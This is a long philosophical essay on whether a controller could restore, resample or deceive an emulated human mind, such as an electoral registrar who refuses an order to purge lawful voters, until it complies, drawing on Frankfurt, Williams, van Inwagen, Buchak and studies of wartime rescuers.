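# Restoring, re-running or copying an emulated mind until it obeys an order it refused

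## What an emulated mind is, and what saving and restoring one allows

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's mind on a computer. Technicians would scan a human brain in enough detail to build a software model of it. Given simulated senses and something like a body, the model would think and act as that person would. Nobody has done this for a human being, but philosophers and computer scientists have written about it for decades, partly because whoever controlled the hardware could do things to an emulated mind that can't be done to a living brain. They could save it, restart it from the saved state, and run as many copies as the hardware could support.

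Someone could use this power to try to make an emulation obey. When a person refuses an order they think wrong, whoever gave it can argue, threaten or find somebody else, but cannot return the person to the hour before the order and try again. The controller of an emulation, meaning whoever decides what it hears, when it runs and which of its runs survive, could do that. Whether trying again would overcome the refusal depends on whether the refusal comes from a fixed trait of character, something closer to chance, or a policy the mind has adopted for every occasion on which it might face the order.

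### Emulation and simulation

An emulation matches a brain's output by reproducing the causal processes inside the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves as the original does for the same underlying reasons. A simulation matches the output too, but can do so by any internal means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows this distinction, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in a 2008 roadmap for the field.

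Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. Likewise, if the model refused an order, it would be producing the sort of sentence the diarist tends to write, whereas an emulation would refuse because of whatever in the diarist's brain makes her refuse things.

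Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had complete wiring maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, but nobody had recorded every electrical pulse of every neuron in any organism's brain. They also report that the simulations near human scale used simplified biology. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

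News reports often cover a related project, the digital twin. In The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick explains that a digital twin brain represents a specific individual and stays connected to the biological brain through data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a brain model on data that scientists would collect over five years. A twin in Zhang's sense needs correcting as the living person changes, whereas an emulation starts from one scan and then develops separately from the person, so its controller can keep the scan and restart from it.

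### Snapshots and runs

A controller could save and restore an emulated mind much as computer operators save and restore a server. Before a risky update, operators save the server's complete state, and if the update goes wrong they return to that state, which has no trace of the update. A *snapshot* is the complete saved state of an emulation, including its memories, mood, half-finished thoughts, simulated room and any message that has arrived but that it has not yet read. The *template* is the scanned person, or the saved scan from which copies start. A *run* is one stretch of an emulation's life, from a snapshot to the moment when the controller stops or saves it.

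*Restoring* means discarding a run and starting again from an earlier snapshot. The mind remembers nothing of the discarded run, because the snapshot was taken before it. *Resampling* means making many runs from one snapshot, in turn or all at once, and keeping one with the wanted outcome. In both cases the controller remembers the earlier attempts, so after twenty of them he has seen the mind react to the order twenty times, while the mind believes it is hearing the order for the first time.

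### The registrar

Suppose a government uses an emulation as the registrar of its electoral roll. The template is a career election official who agreed to a scan late in her working life. By law, only the registrar can strike a name from the roll. She also chooses which entries to examine and answers voters who complain. One Monday, shortly before an election, a minister orders her to strike several thousand people from the roll in districts that favour the opposition. She checks the names, finds that they are all lawful voters, and refuses. The minister, who is also the controller, has a snapshot of her from eight o'clock that morning, before she read the order.

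His simplest option is to restore the snapshot and send the same order in the same words. He then makes no deliberate change and relies on the registrar to answer differently of her own accord.

He can also restore her and change the *setting*, meaning everything she sees and hears when she receives the order. The new message might list the voters as dead or attach a forged court ruling. It might come from a colleague she trusts, or split the purge into a series of routine corrections that would not raise suspicion. He can also restore an earlier snapshot, from before she read the newspaper article that made her wary of the ministry. She gives reasons each time she refuses, and he can write the next version of the order to answer them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has warned about this power to rewind a mind and try again.

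Or he can resample by starting a hundred copies from eight o'clock, waiting for one to sign, and deleting the rest. A hundred one-hour runs take an hour on a hundred machines or a hundred hours on one, and the computing bill is about the same either way. He can also give each copy a different version of the order, which combines resampling with changing the setting.

These procedures can succeed or fail separately. Repetition will not work on a registrar whose answer never varies, and neither will resampling across a hundred identical copies of her, but a good forgery may still deceive her. If she strikes the names because a forged ruling says that the voters have died, she has not given up her conscience, because as far as she knows the job is routine and lawful. The voters still lose their votes, but her case is not evidence that repeated runs wear down a person's principles.

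The minister can use any of these procedures without knowing how a brain works, just as someone can copy a file without knowing the language it is written in. Editing a mind would require far more knowledge. To edit out the registrar's scruples, an engineer would have to find them among the connections of some 86 billion neurons and alter them without wrecking the skills that make her useful. The science is not close to that. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring a neuron's function from structure alone as an unsolved problem, and say researchers do not yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. A team could in principle reproduce a brain's parts accurately enough for the whole to work while having little idea which parts do what. If so, people would be able to restore and resample the first working emulation, but might not be able to edit one until much later.

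### Why software repeats itself

There is a catch in the minister's plan to restore the registrar and simply repeat the order. A program is a fixed rule that takes the present state of the machine, any input that arrives and any random numbers the program draws, and gives the next state. With *s* for the state, *x* for the input, *r* for the random numbers and *t* for the step, the rule is:

*s*(*t*+1) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *r*(*t*))

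If two runs begin from the same *s* and receive the same *x* and *r* at each step, their states match after the first step, and so after every later step. The restored registrar would therefore read the order at the same speed, hesitate over the same name and refuse in the same words. A hundred copies run this way would all refuse identically, so the minister would learn nothing more from a hundred copies than from one.

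A different answer therefore requires something in the run to be different, and noise is the obvious candidate. Real synapses, the junctions between neurons, often release no chemical signal when a pulse arrives. A modeller can imitate this with random numbers, which computers usually produce by formula from a starting number called a seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. If the snapshot includes the state of this generator, the restored registrar gets the same random numbers as before. To change them, the minister only has to put in a new seed, which takes one line of code.

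Timing can also make a difference, even if nobody intends it. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual format, which keeps about sixteen significant digits, 10<sup>16</sup> + 1 − 10<sup>16</sup> comes to 0 when worked from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and to 1 when the subtraction is done first. An emulation on thousands of processors would add up partial results as they arrived, and if a shift of a few millionths of a second changed that order, the last digits would change too. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this slows the computation, so a controller can choose whether runs repeat exactly.

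The remaining source of difference is the setting, where changing one word of the order is enough to make the states diverge. How often any such difference would grow large enough to turn a refusal into consent depends more on people than on computers, and the best evidence comes from experiments in which people face the same choice more than once.

Exact repetition lets the minister replay Monday morning up to the second before the registrar refused, change one thing, and know that this change caused any difference in what follows. Interrogators and advertisers have always had to guess at the effect of such changes, because they cannot put the same person back in the same moment.

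### Conscience as a check

The registrar's refusal matters beyond her own office because rulers depend on clerks, police officers, judges and soldiers to carry out their orders. Any of them may refuse, and a ruler who expects enough refusals may never give the order. Conscience as a check is the limit on a ruler's power that comes from needing people who may refuse a wrongful order. It works partly through delay and publicity. Dismissing an official takes time, her successor may also refuse, and she can go to a court or a newspaper in the meantime. How much such refusals have restrained rulers is a question for political history, but restoring the registrar would weaken each of these obstacles. Her successor would be the same registrar with no memory of having objected, she would be at her desk within minutes, and no one but the minister would remember Monday's refusal.

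### "Lena"

The best-known depiction of an emulated mind that is saved and restarted is "Lena", a short story that the British writer and programmer Sam Hughes published in 2021 under the pen name qntm. Written in the flat style of an encyclopedia article, it describes MMAcevedo, the first human brain scan that could be run on a computer. Researchers made the scan in 2031 from a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo Álvarez. Over the following decades, people copy the file without limit and repeatedly start it from the same moment to make it drive vehicles, sort images and do other work.

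Most of the story's horror lies in its practical advice. MMAcevedo cooperates best when given a current date in 2033, from which it concludes that the original Acevedo is still alive. If it learns that he has died, it becomes dismayed and reluctant to work. Most other scans wake in terror and need standard procedures such as "red-washing" and "blue-washing" to make them cooperate, but this one wakes in good spirits and needs none. On menial jobs its work gets worse after 200 to 300 hours of its own time, and it revolts within another hundred hours, whereas scans that the industry made for such jobs stay docile for thousands of hours. In the registrar's terms, the users of MMAcevedo restore it and change the setting, and they have learned by trial which lie works best. They hardly need to resample. The story doesn't deal with conscience, since MMAcevedo's resistance comes from drudgery and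 despair, and nobody orders it to wrong a third party.

As fiction, "Lena" is not evidence that any of this would succeed, and qntm did not offer it as a forecast. He followed it with a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading" (dated to January 2022 in Mercator's 2023 *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective*). In a passage from the post that a reader quotes in stickynotememo's forum thread *Lena by qntm (2021)*, qntm describes a business owner's ideal in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API" (the interface through which one program calls on another), so that the workers have no power and the owner no longer has to think about pensions, leave or lunch breaks. Another reader in the thread, TophWells, asks why the people in the story repeat their cooperation procedure every time they start a scan, when they could do it once and save the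 result. TophWells takes this as a sign that the story is a parable. It is also a fair technical point, and Carl Shulman's work on the economics of emulation relies on such a workforce of saved copies.

### Death or a loss of memory

When the minister discards the run that refused, he may have killed someone, or he may have made the registrar forget a morning. Both descriptions assume that an emulation has experiences. Sandberg, in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), recommends assuming that an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original has, and treating it accordingly. He also points out that stopping an emulation is unlike killing an animal, because the emulation can start again if its state survives. But the minister keeps only the state from eight o'clock, so nothing from the hours after it can be restored.

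The case for calling a restore amnesia goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intention, which can hold to a greater or lesser degree. He described real sleeping pills, which he had taken, that leave no memory of the last half-hour before sleep. Whoever wakes up continues the self from before that half-hour, not the self who lived through it. People would find that strange, but few would call the pill fatal. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), applies Parfit's view to emulations and argues that some of them could accept deletion calmly if copies with the same values carried on.

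Someone who thinks discarding the run is a death can reply that Parfit's sleeper has the same living brain in the morning, while nothing continues from the registrar who refused. She knew something no later registrar will know, acted on it, and might well have begged to go on. The reply looks stronger for longer runs. Losing a morning is like a blackout from drinking, but losing ten years of friendships and changes of mind is hard to describe as forgetting.

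Resampling raises a difficulty for both positions. If a hundred registrars are awake at once and the minister deletes ninety-nine, "amnesia" seems a poor word for what happens to them. The word seems more apt if he runs them one after another on a single machine, each with no memory of the last, although the registrars live through the same hours and the same number of runs end either way. Anyone who sees killing when the copies run at once and mere forgetting when they run in turn has to explain why the schedule should matter so much. The answer affects what a registrar has to lose by refusing if she suspects the minister will discard her, but not whether he gets his signature.

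## The view that refusal is fixed by a person's character

Someone who knew the registrar well might tell the minister that restoring her would be pointless. She refused because she is honest and has spent her career protecting the roll, and she was just as honest at eight o'clock that morning. On this view, the restored registrar will refuse again, and so will each of a hundred copies, even if each copy gets different random numbers.

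The *compliance rate*, written *q*, is the probability that one run from a given snapshot, in a given setting, obeys the order. People who think character fixes refusal can make a modest claim or a bolder one. The modest claim is that for some people and some orders, *q* is zero, or too close to zero for anyone to wait for an exception, if the person understands what the order involves. The bolder claim is that some people are *fixed refusers*, whose compliance rate is zero in every setting the controller can produce, including settings in which the person is deceived. Philosophers have defended the modest claim well, but it gives the bolder one little support.

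### Acts a person cannot bring herself to do

David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt agrees that this preference contains no error of logic, but thinks anyone who really held it would be crazy. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he argues that the defect is in the will. A sane person cannot choose to let the world be destroyed to spare her finger, even if she has the strength and skill to carry out that choice, and her refusal does not come from weighing one against the other. Frankfurt calls such a choice "unthinkable" and the limit on her will a volitional necessity.

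The limit set by a person's character can hold even against her own judgment. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child, and then finds that she can't go through with it.

Frankfurt traces these limits to what a person cares about. In his sense, someone who cares about a thing wants it and also wants to go on wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it fades. People cannot always stop caring about something just by deciding to. If the registrar cares about the voters in this way, she cared about them at eight o'clock, and every copy the minister starts from the snapshot will care about them too.

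Frankfurt also describes a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. The father recoils from it, and Frankfurt argues that the desire gives him no reason at all to act. Random numbers in an emulation might produce a similar urge in the registrar, perhaps to sign and be done with it, and she would reject it. But Frankfurt accepts that an urge can sometimes overpower the person who rejects it, so that she acts against her will. He would not count that as the registrar's free act, but the minister would still have the signature he wanted. Volitional necessity therefore limits what she does willingly more firmly than it limits what might happen in one run out of millions.

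### Williams's moral incapacity

In his 1993 essay *Moral incapacity*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams gave an account of people who say "I can't do that" about something they have every practical means of doing. Roman Altshuler explains this account in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013).

If the electoral database has locked the registrar out, she is unable to strike the names in the ordinary sense. A psychological incapacity is different. Altshuler's example is eating the brains of living monkeys, which someone might try to do but would fail. A person with a moral incapacity doesn't try. She also isn't merely unwilling, like a clerk who won't work on Sundays until the ministry doubles the overtime pay. Williams held that rewards cannot overcome a moral incapacity, and that a person cannot drop it by choosing to, since "nothing one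 can lose at will is an incapacity".

Williams also connects moral incapacity with deliberation, the process of working out what to do. People treat a psychological incapacity as a fact to plan around. A scholar who knows he can never write a paper a month early doesn't consider doing so. A moral incapacity is the conclusion someone reaches by applying her character to the case in front of her. Altshuler's example is an honest butler who, when a constable asks whether his master is at home, finds that he must answer yes. Plenty of honest people would have lied, so honesty alone doesn't determine his answer, and he learns something about himself by facing the question.

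Some cases seem to involve no such reasoning. The philosopher Craig Taylor describes a revolutionary who deliberates, decides to kill a man who has betrayed his group, and then cannot pull the trigger, though all his reasoning favoured shooting. Williams answers that the agent need not have reasoned his way to the conclusion that he cannot shoot, as long as his character could have led him to it through deliberation.

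Frankfurt and Williams would therefore read the registrar's behaviour differently. Frankfurt thinks something is already wrong with a man who has to deliberate about destroying the world to save his finger, even if he decides against it. By that standard, an hour of agonising on Monday would suggest that signing was a real option for her. On Williams's account, she could agonise for an hour and still discover that she can't sign. If she deliberates soundly, her conclusion expresses dispositions she already had, so she should reach it again when the minister restores her.

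### Luther's "I can do no other"

In 1521 an imperial assembly at Worms called on Martin Luther to take back his writings against the Church. He is said to have answered, "Here I stand, I can do no other", although the words are missing from the transcripts made at the time. Frankfurt used the case in a 1982 essay. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, a commentary on addiction, repeats his point that Luther was not claiming that recanting was logically or causally impossible, since Luther knew he could do it.

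Many philosophers have held that an act is free, and to a person's credit, only if she could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. In *Elbow Room* (1984), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered Luther, who said he could do no other, as a counterexample. Dennett says that Luther may have been exaggerating but was certainly not trying to escape responsibility, and that nobody admires him less for having had no alternative.

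Suppose someone could restore Luther to the moment before his answer, and did so a thousand times, each time with a different cough in the hall or a different ache in his back. On Dennett's reading, if Luther refused every time, that would be excellent evidence that the refusal came from him and what he believed. If he recanted in four hundred of the runs, his actual refusal would look more like luck. By the same reasoning, if the minister re-ran the registrar many times and never got a signature, that would count in the registrar's favour, because it would show that the refusal was her own.

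Dennett accepted that such people might not refuse in every setting. He hoped, and thought it very likely, that nobody could induce him to torture an innocent person by offering him a thousand dollars. But he said he probably would do it if space pirates threatened to destroy the world otherwise, which he considered a vastly different case.

Peter van Inwagen's argument about replaying a choice is the best-known case for treating free decisions as chancy, but he also argues that people like Luther cannot do what they regard as indefensible. Speaks's lecture notes *The scope of free will* (2009) set out his reasoning, which starts from the principle that if I have no choice about one fact, and no choice about whether it leads to a second, then I have no choice about the second. Someone who regards an act as indefensible has no choice at that moment about seeing it that way, and no choice about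 the fact that a person who sees it that way won't do it, so she has no choice about not doing it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reply in *When the Will is Free* that someone can believe freedom is incompatible with determinism without accepting such severe limits on what people can do.

Van Inwagen's category is also narrow. It includes only cases where the person regards the act as clearly wrong, has no desire to do it, and sees no objection at all to leaving it undone. The registrar may well see an objection to refusing, since the minister can dismiss or delete her. If she does, van Inwagen's argument does not cover her refusal, even though resisting that kind of pressure is most of what people mean by conscience.

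### What rescuers of Jews told interviewers

The best-known testimony about having had no choice comes from people who hid or helped Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. Samuel and Pearl Oliner published the largest study, *The Altruistic Personality*, in 1988. Their team interviewed 406 rescuers, 150 survivors, and 126 non-rescuers who resembled the rescuers in age, sex, education and wartime location. More than 70 per cent of the rescuers said they had taken only minutes to decide to help for the first time, and 80 per cent said they had consulted nobody.

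Kristen Monroe, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, used fewer and longer interviews. In 1988 she believed in rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by self-interest, but she set out to study altruism because the theory seemed to fail there, according to UCI News' *Of human bonds*. In 1997 she told the Los Angeles Times that altruism rests on seeing a common humanity in others, and that much of it is spontaneous. Monroe (2004), in *The Hand of Compassion*, presents five rescuers at length and concludes that their sense of who they were left them no choice but to act. One of them, Irene, hid eighteen Jews in the home of a German major, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book.

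These accounts closely match Frankfurt's description of the unthinkable, and they come from people who had risked their lives. But most of the interviews took place about forty years after the events, when a rescuer had told the story many times and had perhaps received a medal for it, and memory tends to smooth out hesitation. According to Facing History's *Understanding Rescue*, most rescuers also insist that what they did was normal and that anyone would have done it, yet most of their neighbours did not. They may make this mistake because someone who cannot imagine turning a fugitive away finds it hard to imagine anyone else doing so. The mistake shows that a sincere feeling about what people must do can be a bad guide to what they will do.

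A bigger problem is that researchers found the rescuers by looking for people who had already helped. If fugitives knocked at a thousand doors and everyone who answered had a 40 per cent chance of letting them in, about four hundred people would become rescuers. An interviewer who visited those four hundred decades later could hear each of them say they had had no choice, although any of them might have shut the door on another night. The Oliners' comparison group shows that rescuers and non-rescuers differed on average, but nobody could observe how the same person would respond to the same knock a second time.

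Circumstances also mattered. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in 2000 and found that people who were directly asked for help were much more likely to give it. A defender of the character view can answer that being asked is a matter of opportunity, and that someone with a rescuer's character may never get the chance to act on it.

The rescuers' actions over time are better evidence than their memory of the first decision. Irene hid eighteen people for months and could have given up on any morning, but she went on. Those mornings were not independent trials, because she remembered the earlier ones and had come to know the people in her care, while a restored registrar would not remember the earlier attempts. Still, her persistence suggests that some convictions survive a great deal of fear, tiredness and bad luck.

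### How a decision can be steady when neurons are not

Synapses fail at random, but this does not guarantee that every decision will sometimes go the other way, because machines with noisy parts can behave very reliably. For example, heat makes the voltage that stores a bit in a computer's memory jitter constantly, yet the bit almost never flips, because the jitter is tiny compared with the gap between the voltages for 0 and 1.

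A crude model shows how this might work for a decision. Suppose 10,000 neurons decide by majority vote whether to refuse the order, and each votes to refuse with a probability of 55 per cent. On average 5,500 vote to refuse, so about 500 would have to switch to change the outcome. If the neurons vote independently, the total typically varies by only about 50 votes from run to run, and the registrar would comply in fewer than one run in 10<sup>23</sup>. If the probability were 50.1 per cent, the average would be 5,010, and she would comply in about 42 per cent of runs. The neurons would be equally noisy in both cases, so the difference comes from how far her reasons are from balance.

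Real neurons share inputs, so they also tend to share errors. If the votes of any two neurons had a correlation of 0.01, the typical variation in the first example would rise from about 50 votes to about 500, and the registrar would comply in roughly one run in six. A large number of neurons therefore doesn't guarantee a steady decision, though a strong enough conviction could still produce one. If each neuron had a 90 per cent chance of voting to refuse, the majority would on average be 4,000 votes clear of a tie, and the variation would be about 300 even with the correlation.

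No brain counts votes like this, and the bell curve behind these figures is unreliable for events this rare. In some run the registrar might misread the message or have a seizure. So the argument does not show that *q* is exactly zero. But if *q* were one in 10<sup>20</sup>, a billion machines making one-hour runs would take about eleven million years to produce a signature, so the difference from zero would not matter to the minister.

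Frankfurt would object to describing the registrar's refusal as a large majority, since on his account she does not weigh signing as an option at all. This makes little practical difference, because either way the random numbers disturb her decision only slightly, whereas a new message from the minister can change her reasons.

### The same act under another description

Moral incapacity in Williams's sense covers only what a person does intentionally. Altshuler's example is a man who cannot bring himself to defraud a friend but does so unknowingly by signing a letter. People intend an act under some description. The registrar cannot "strike lawful voters from the roll", but she strikes the names of dead voters every week. If the minister sends her a forged list of deaths, she may have no incapacity to overcome in striking those names.

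A defender of the view can say that a deceived registrar has the same character, and is as conscientious, as the one who refused. Her character also affects how easily the minister can fool her. Someone who can't wrong the voters may also be unable to approve several thousand deletions without checking them, and on Monday she did check. Some acts are also hard to disguise. For example, a soldier ordered to shoot a child standing in front of him can see what he would be doing.

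These replies work well for the modest claim, which is about people who understand the order, but they do much less to support the idea of a fixed refuser. Checking protects the registrar only if she can check something the minister doesn't control, and he controls everything she sees, including the death records. He also doesn't need to tell an outright lie. If he split the purge into small batches, she would know every fact about each batch without ever facing the question she answered on Monday.

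The minister could also exploit a conflict between two of the registrar's moral incapacities. In *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999), Michael Clark addresses such conflicts by saying that a moral incapacity holds other things being equal, and argues that this qualification leaves the element of necessity intact. That may be right as philosophy, but the minister could use the qualification. He could tell the registrar that a militia will burn the polling stations with people inside unless she strikes the names. Even if she is morally incapable both of removing lawful voters and of letting people burn, she will have to do one or the other.

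### Mistakes about what one would never do

People are often wrong about how firmly they would refuse. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001) asked young women how they would react if a man interviewing them for a job asked sexually harassing questions, and 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then had a man interview 50 women who thought they were applying for a real job. He asked half of them the harassing questions, and none of those women refused to answer. The women who imagined the interview mostly expected to feel angry, but fear was more common among those who went through it. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are a more famous example of the gap between how people expect to act and what they do.

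The registrar's statement that she could never strike a lawful voter from the rolls is weak evidence that she couldn't. The first difficulty Clark raises for Williams's idea is that the person may not really be incapable, and Dennett allowed for that possibility in Luther's case.

Williams can accept all of this, because on his account a person discovers a moral incapacity by facing the choice. She can be wrong about it beforehand, just as she can be wrong about how far she can swim. People also make the opposite mistake. Taylor's revolutionary was sure he could shoot, and Frankfurt's mother was sure she could give up her child, but both found that they couldn't. The women in the harassment study were predicting their behaviour in a situation that was new to most of them. An official who has refused unlawful orders before, and suffered for it, has better grounds for her prediction.

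This reply makes the view harder to refute but also harder to apply. If the registrar obeys in some run, a defender can always say that she never had the incapacity. Neither asking her in advance nor seeing her refuse once can prove that she would refuse in every run. The minister is better placed than anyone to find out, since he can restore her and try again.

Frankfurt argued that without such limits our decisions would be arbitrary and our will too empty to be our own. John Davenport rejects this in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, arguing that people can form their deepest commitments while remaining able to choose otherwise. If Davenport is right, the registrar could be thoroughly conscientious and still have a compliance rate above zero.

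### What the minister would have to do instead

If the registrar's character determines her refusal, the minister gains nothing by restoring her and sending the same order, or by resampling, which only adds to his computing costs. To get the order carried out, he has to change what she believes or cares about, or use somebody else.

Changing the emulated mind's beliefs means deceiving her. This looks like the easiest way to get her to obey, because the person giving the order controls her surroundings. The deception has to be good, since she checks things, but only he can learn from each failed attempt.

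Nobody knows enough about the brain to edit out what the registrar cares about, but the minister might be able to change it slowly. Frankfurt says that people can't start or stop loving something at will, but can sometimes arrange matters so that a love is more or less likely to develop or last. The minister could run the registrar for years of subjective time among colleagues who despise the voters, with news that gives her every reason to share their view, and only then send the order. This might change her character enough that she signs willingly. But she would then be a different official from the one whose judgment and experience he wanted, and the change might damage much else that made her good at the job.

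His last option is to replace her with an emulation of a less scrupulous election official. Rulers have always been able to replace living officials this way, if they could find someone competent and willing. The fact that the registrar would refuse in every run does not show how many other officials would.

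## The view that refusal is a matter of chance and can be waited out

The minister may accept that the registrar is honest and still expect to get her signature, because he only needs her to sign once. Perhaps she would refuse in ninety-nine runs out of a hundred and sign in the other because she felt a little more tired or a different thought came to her first. A living official with the same odds of signing would look incorruptible, since nobody could ask her the same question a hundred times on the same morning.

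Paul Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) describes how a person living as software might use encryption to protect herself from whoever owns the hardware. In the best case, he writes, encryption would stop an attacker from tampering with her, but no method on an ordinary computer could stop the attacker from running her many times. The attacker could save a snapshot and expose it to a billion different inputs until one drew the response he wanted. Being wary in most situations would not protect her, because the attacker has to find only one in which she lets her guard down, and can then build on it.

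Christiano's attacker changes the inputs and follows up each success, but the simplest version of the plan only repeats the same order in the same words with new random numbers. Since 2000, philosophers have argued about a similar procedure in which God takes the minister's role.

### Van Inwagen's rollback argument

Peter van Inwagen denied that people like Luther can do what they regard as indefensible, but he thought that other decisions look like chance if nothing settles them in advance. His argument is in his 2000 paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery", and Bernáth and Tőzsér quote it at length in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument* (2020).

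Van Inwagen imagines that Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and that she freely tells the truth. He supposes that nothing beforehand, including her own state of mind, settled which she would do. God then returns the universe to its exact state a minute before she spoke and lets events go forward again. Nothing settles her choice this time either, so she may lie.

God does this a thousand times. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of truths to settle on some figure, much as the proportion of heads does when someone keeps tossing a coin. The figure could be 70 per cent, but he takes the simplest case, in which Alice tells the truth about half the time. *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) reproduces the passage with his invented counts, which are 53 truths and 48 lies after a hundred replays, and 493 truths and 508 lies after a thousand. (The totals come to 101 and 1,001,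 apparently because he includes the original choice.)

Van Inwagen imagines God replaying a choice of Alice's many times. Someone who had watched 726 replays, he writes, would have the "inescapable impression" that the outcome of the 727th will be due to chance. But every replay starts from the same state as the original choice. If the outcome of the replay is due to chance, then so was Alice's original choice, even if God had never replayed it, and it's hard to see how she could have decided it.

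Van Inwagen meant this as a puzzle about free will. He already believed that nobody acts freely if the past settles everything they do, and the replays seem to show that people are no freer if the past leaves their choices open. He concluded that free will is a mystery, as Shabo reports in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, and not that nobody is free. He offered no evidence about how often real people would change their answers. Alice could go either way because he stipulated that she could, and he chose one half because it was simple. So the minister can't use the argument to tell whether the registrar is like Alice or like Luther.

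It describes what the minister would do to her, with one difference. God changes nothing between replays and relies on the world being undetermined, whereas the minister puts in new random numbers, probably produced by a formula. A philosopher might deny that this is real indeterminism, but the minister would see the same kind of tally of outcomes.

### Whether she has a compliance rate at all

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Free Acts and Chance* that van Inwagen had no right to assume that the proportions would settle. He evidently relied on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the proportion of heads approaches the coin's true chance of landing heads as the tosses add up. The theorem applies only to repeated, independent trials that all have the same chance of success. We have grounds for thinking that a coin has such a chance, but whether Alice's choice has one is what van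 Inwagen was trying to prove.

Buchak describes a series of replays in which Alice lies in the first, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies keeps swinging between roughly 1/11 and 10/11, however long God continues. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes this series even unlikely. Buchak adds that nobody could test, even in principle, what Alice would do.

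For an emulation, somebody could in principle work out *q*, the chance that it signs. The program takes a snapshot, a setting and a sequence of random numbers, and each possible sequence leads either to a signature or to something else. If the generator makes every sequence equally likely, *q* is the share of sequences that lead to a signature. The minister doesn't know this share, but it exists. Buchak's objection may well be right about living people, but it doesn't help the registrar.

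The registrar would gain little even if her decisions had no definite chance. The minister needs only one yes, not a settled proportion, and in Buchak's own series Alice lies at the first replay. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, similarly thinks the philosophical argument loses none of its force if the chance of Alice's telling the truth is only "about" a half. For the minister, a lower limit on the chance would be enough. If the registrar's chance of signing had no exact value but never fell below one in a thousand, about 3,000 runs would still give him at least a 95 per cent chance of a signature.

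### Whose decision a rare yes is

Suppose the registrar refuses 299 times and signs on the 300th run. The minister will say that nobody forced her and that the decision was hers. Whether he is right depends partly on what a free decision requires.

Buchak's paper defends what she calls chance-incompatibilism, the position that an act cannot be free if it had a definite chance beforehand. On this position the registrar's signature wasn't free, because *q* is a definite chance. But her 299 refusals weren't free either, so the position doesn't help anyone who wants to treat them as her real answer. Buchak also considers a case in which Alice has a definite chance of lying given something that Mary freely does. A chance-incompatibilist will presumably deny that Alice is free when Mary does it. The minister is like Mary, because once he has decided on 300 runs there is a definite chance that one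 of them will produce a signature.

According to Bernáth and Tőzsér, many philosophers who think free will requires an open future would still call a decision free if a chance process in the brain settled it, provided the person's own beliefs, desires and character set that process going. By that standard, the registrar's agreement is as free as her refusals.

In *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, Zac Cogley (2015) also considers how well the pattern of replays fits a person's commitments. He imagines three people who, on the way to an important meeting, see someone being assaulted. Anne is torn between her career and the victim, and she stops to help in about half the replays. Jan also helps in about half, but she firmly believes that helping matters more and has resolved always to do it, so she would be horrified to learn the figure. Stan has the same convictions as Jan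 and helps 978 times out of 1,000. Cogley thinks Anne and Stan are in control of what they do, because their behaviour matches how committed they are to helping, and that Jan isn't.

If the registrar were torn about the purge, like Anne, a yes would represent her as well as a no would. The report of her career suggests she is instead like Stan, in which case the minister can expect about 22 signatures from 1,000 runs. Each would come from her own mind. Cogley distinguishes replays from a case in which a machine stimulates someone's brain and so pre-empts the choice, and new random numbers do not pre-empt hers. But she would sign only when she failed to do what she thinks best, so keeping one signature and deleting the 978 refusals would misrepresent her views.

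The minister's best reply comes from McCall and Lowe (2005), who deny in *Indeterminist Free Will* that variation in a person's choices makes them accidental. In their example, Jane is choosing between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. She leans towards Hawaii for the surfing, then towards Colorado after seeing a photograph of the Grand Canyon, then finds that a beach house costs less than two weeks of trail-riding. If God replayed this a thousand times, she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times. She would weigh the same considerations differently in different replays, but she would always have a reason for her choice.

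The registrar might vary in the same way. In most runs she thinks first of the voters she has met. In one she thinks first that the minister will appoint somebody far worse if she refuses, decides that she can limit the damage by staying, and signs. This would be a considered decision, and she may even defend it afterwards.

McCall and Lowe's account is hard to apply to software, though. They insist that adding separate random events to an otherwise deterministic deliberation, however many, would leave the outcome to chance. They want a continuous process in which the person uses judgement to weigh the reasons. An emulation that draws random numbers at each step looks very much like the arrangement they reject, so someone who accepts their defence of Jane could still doubt that it covers the registrar.

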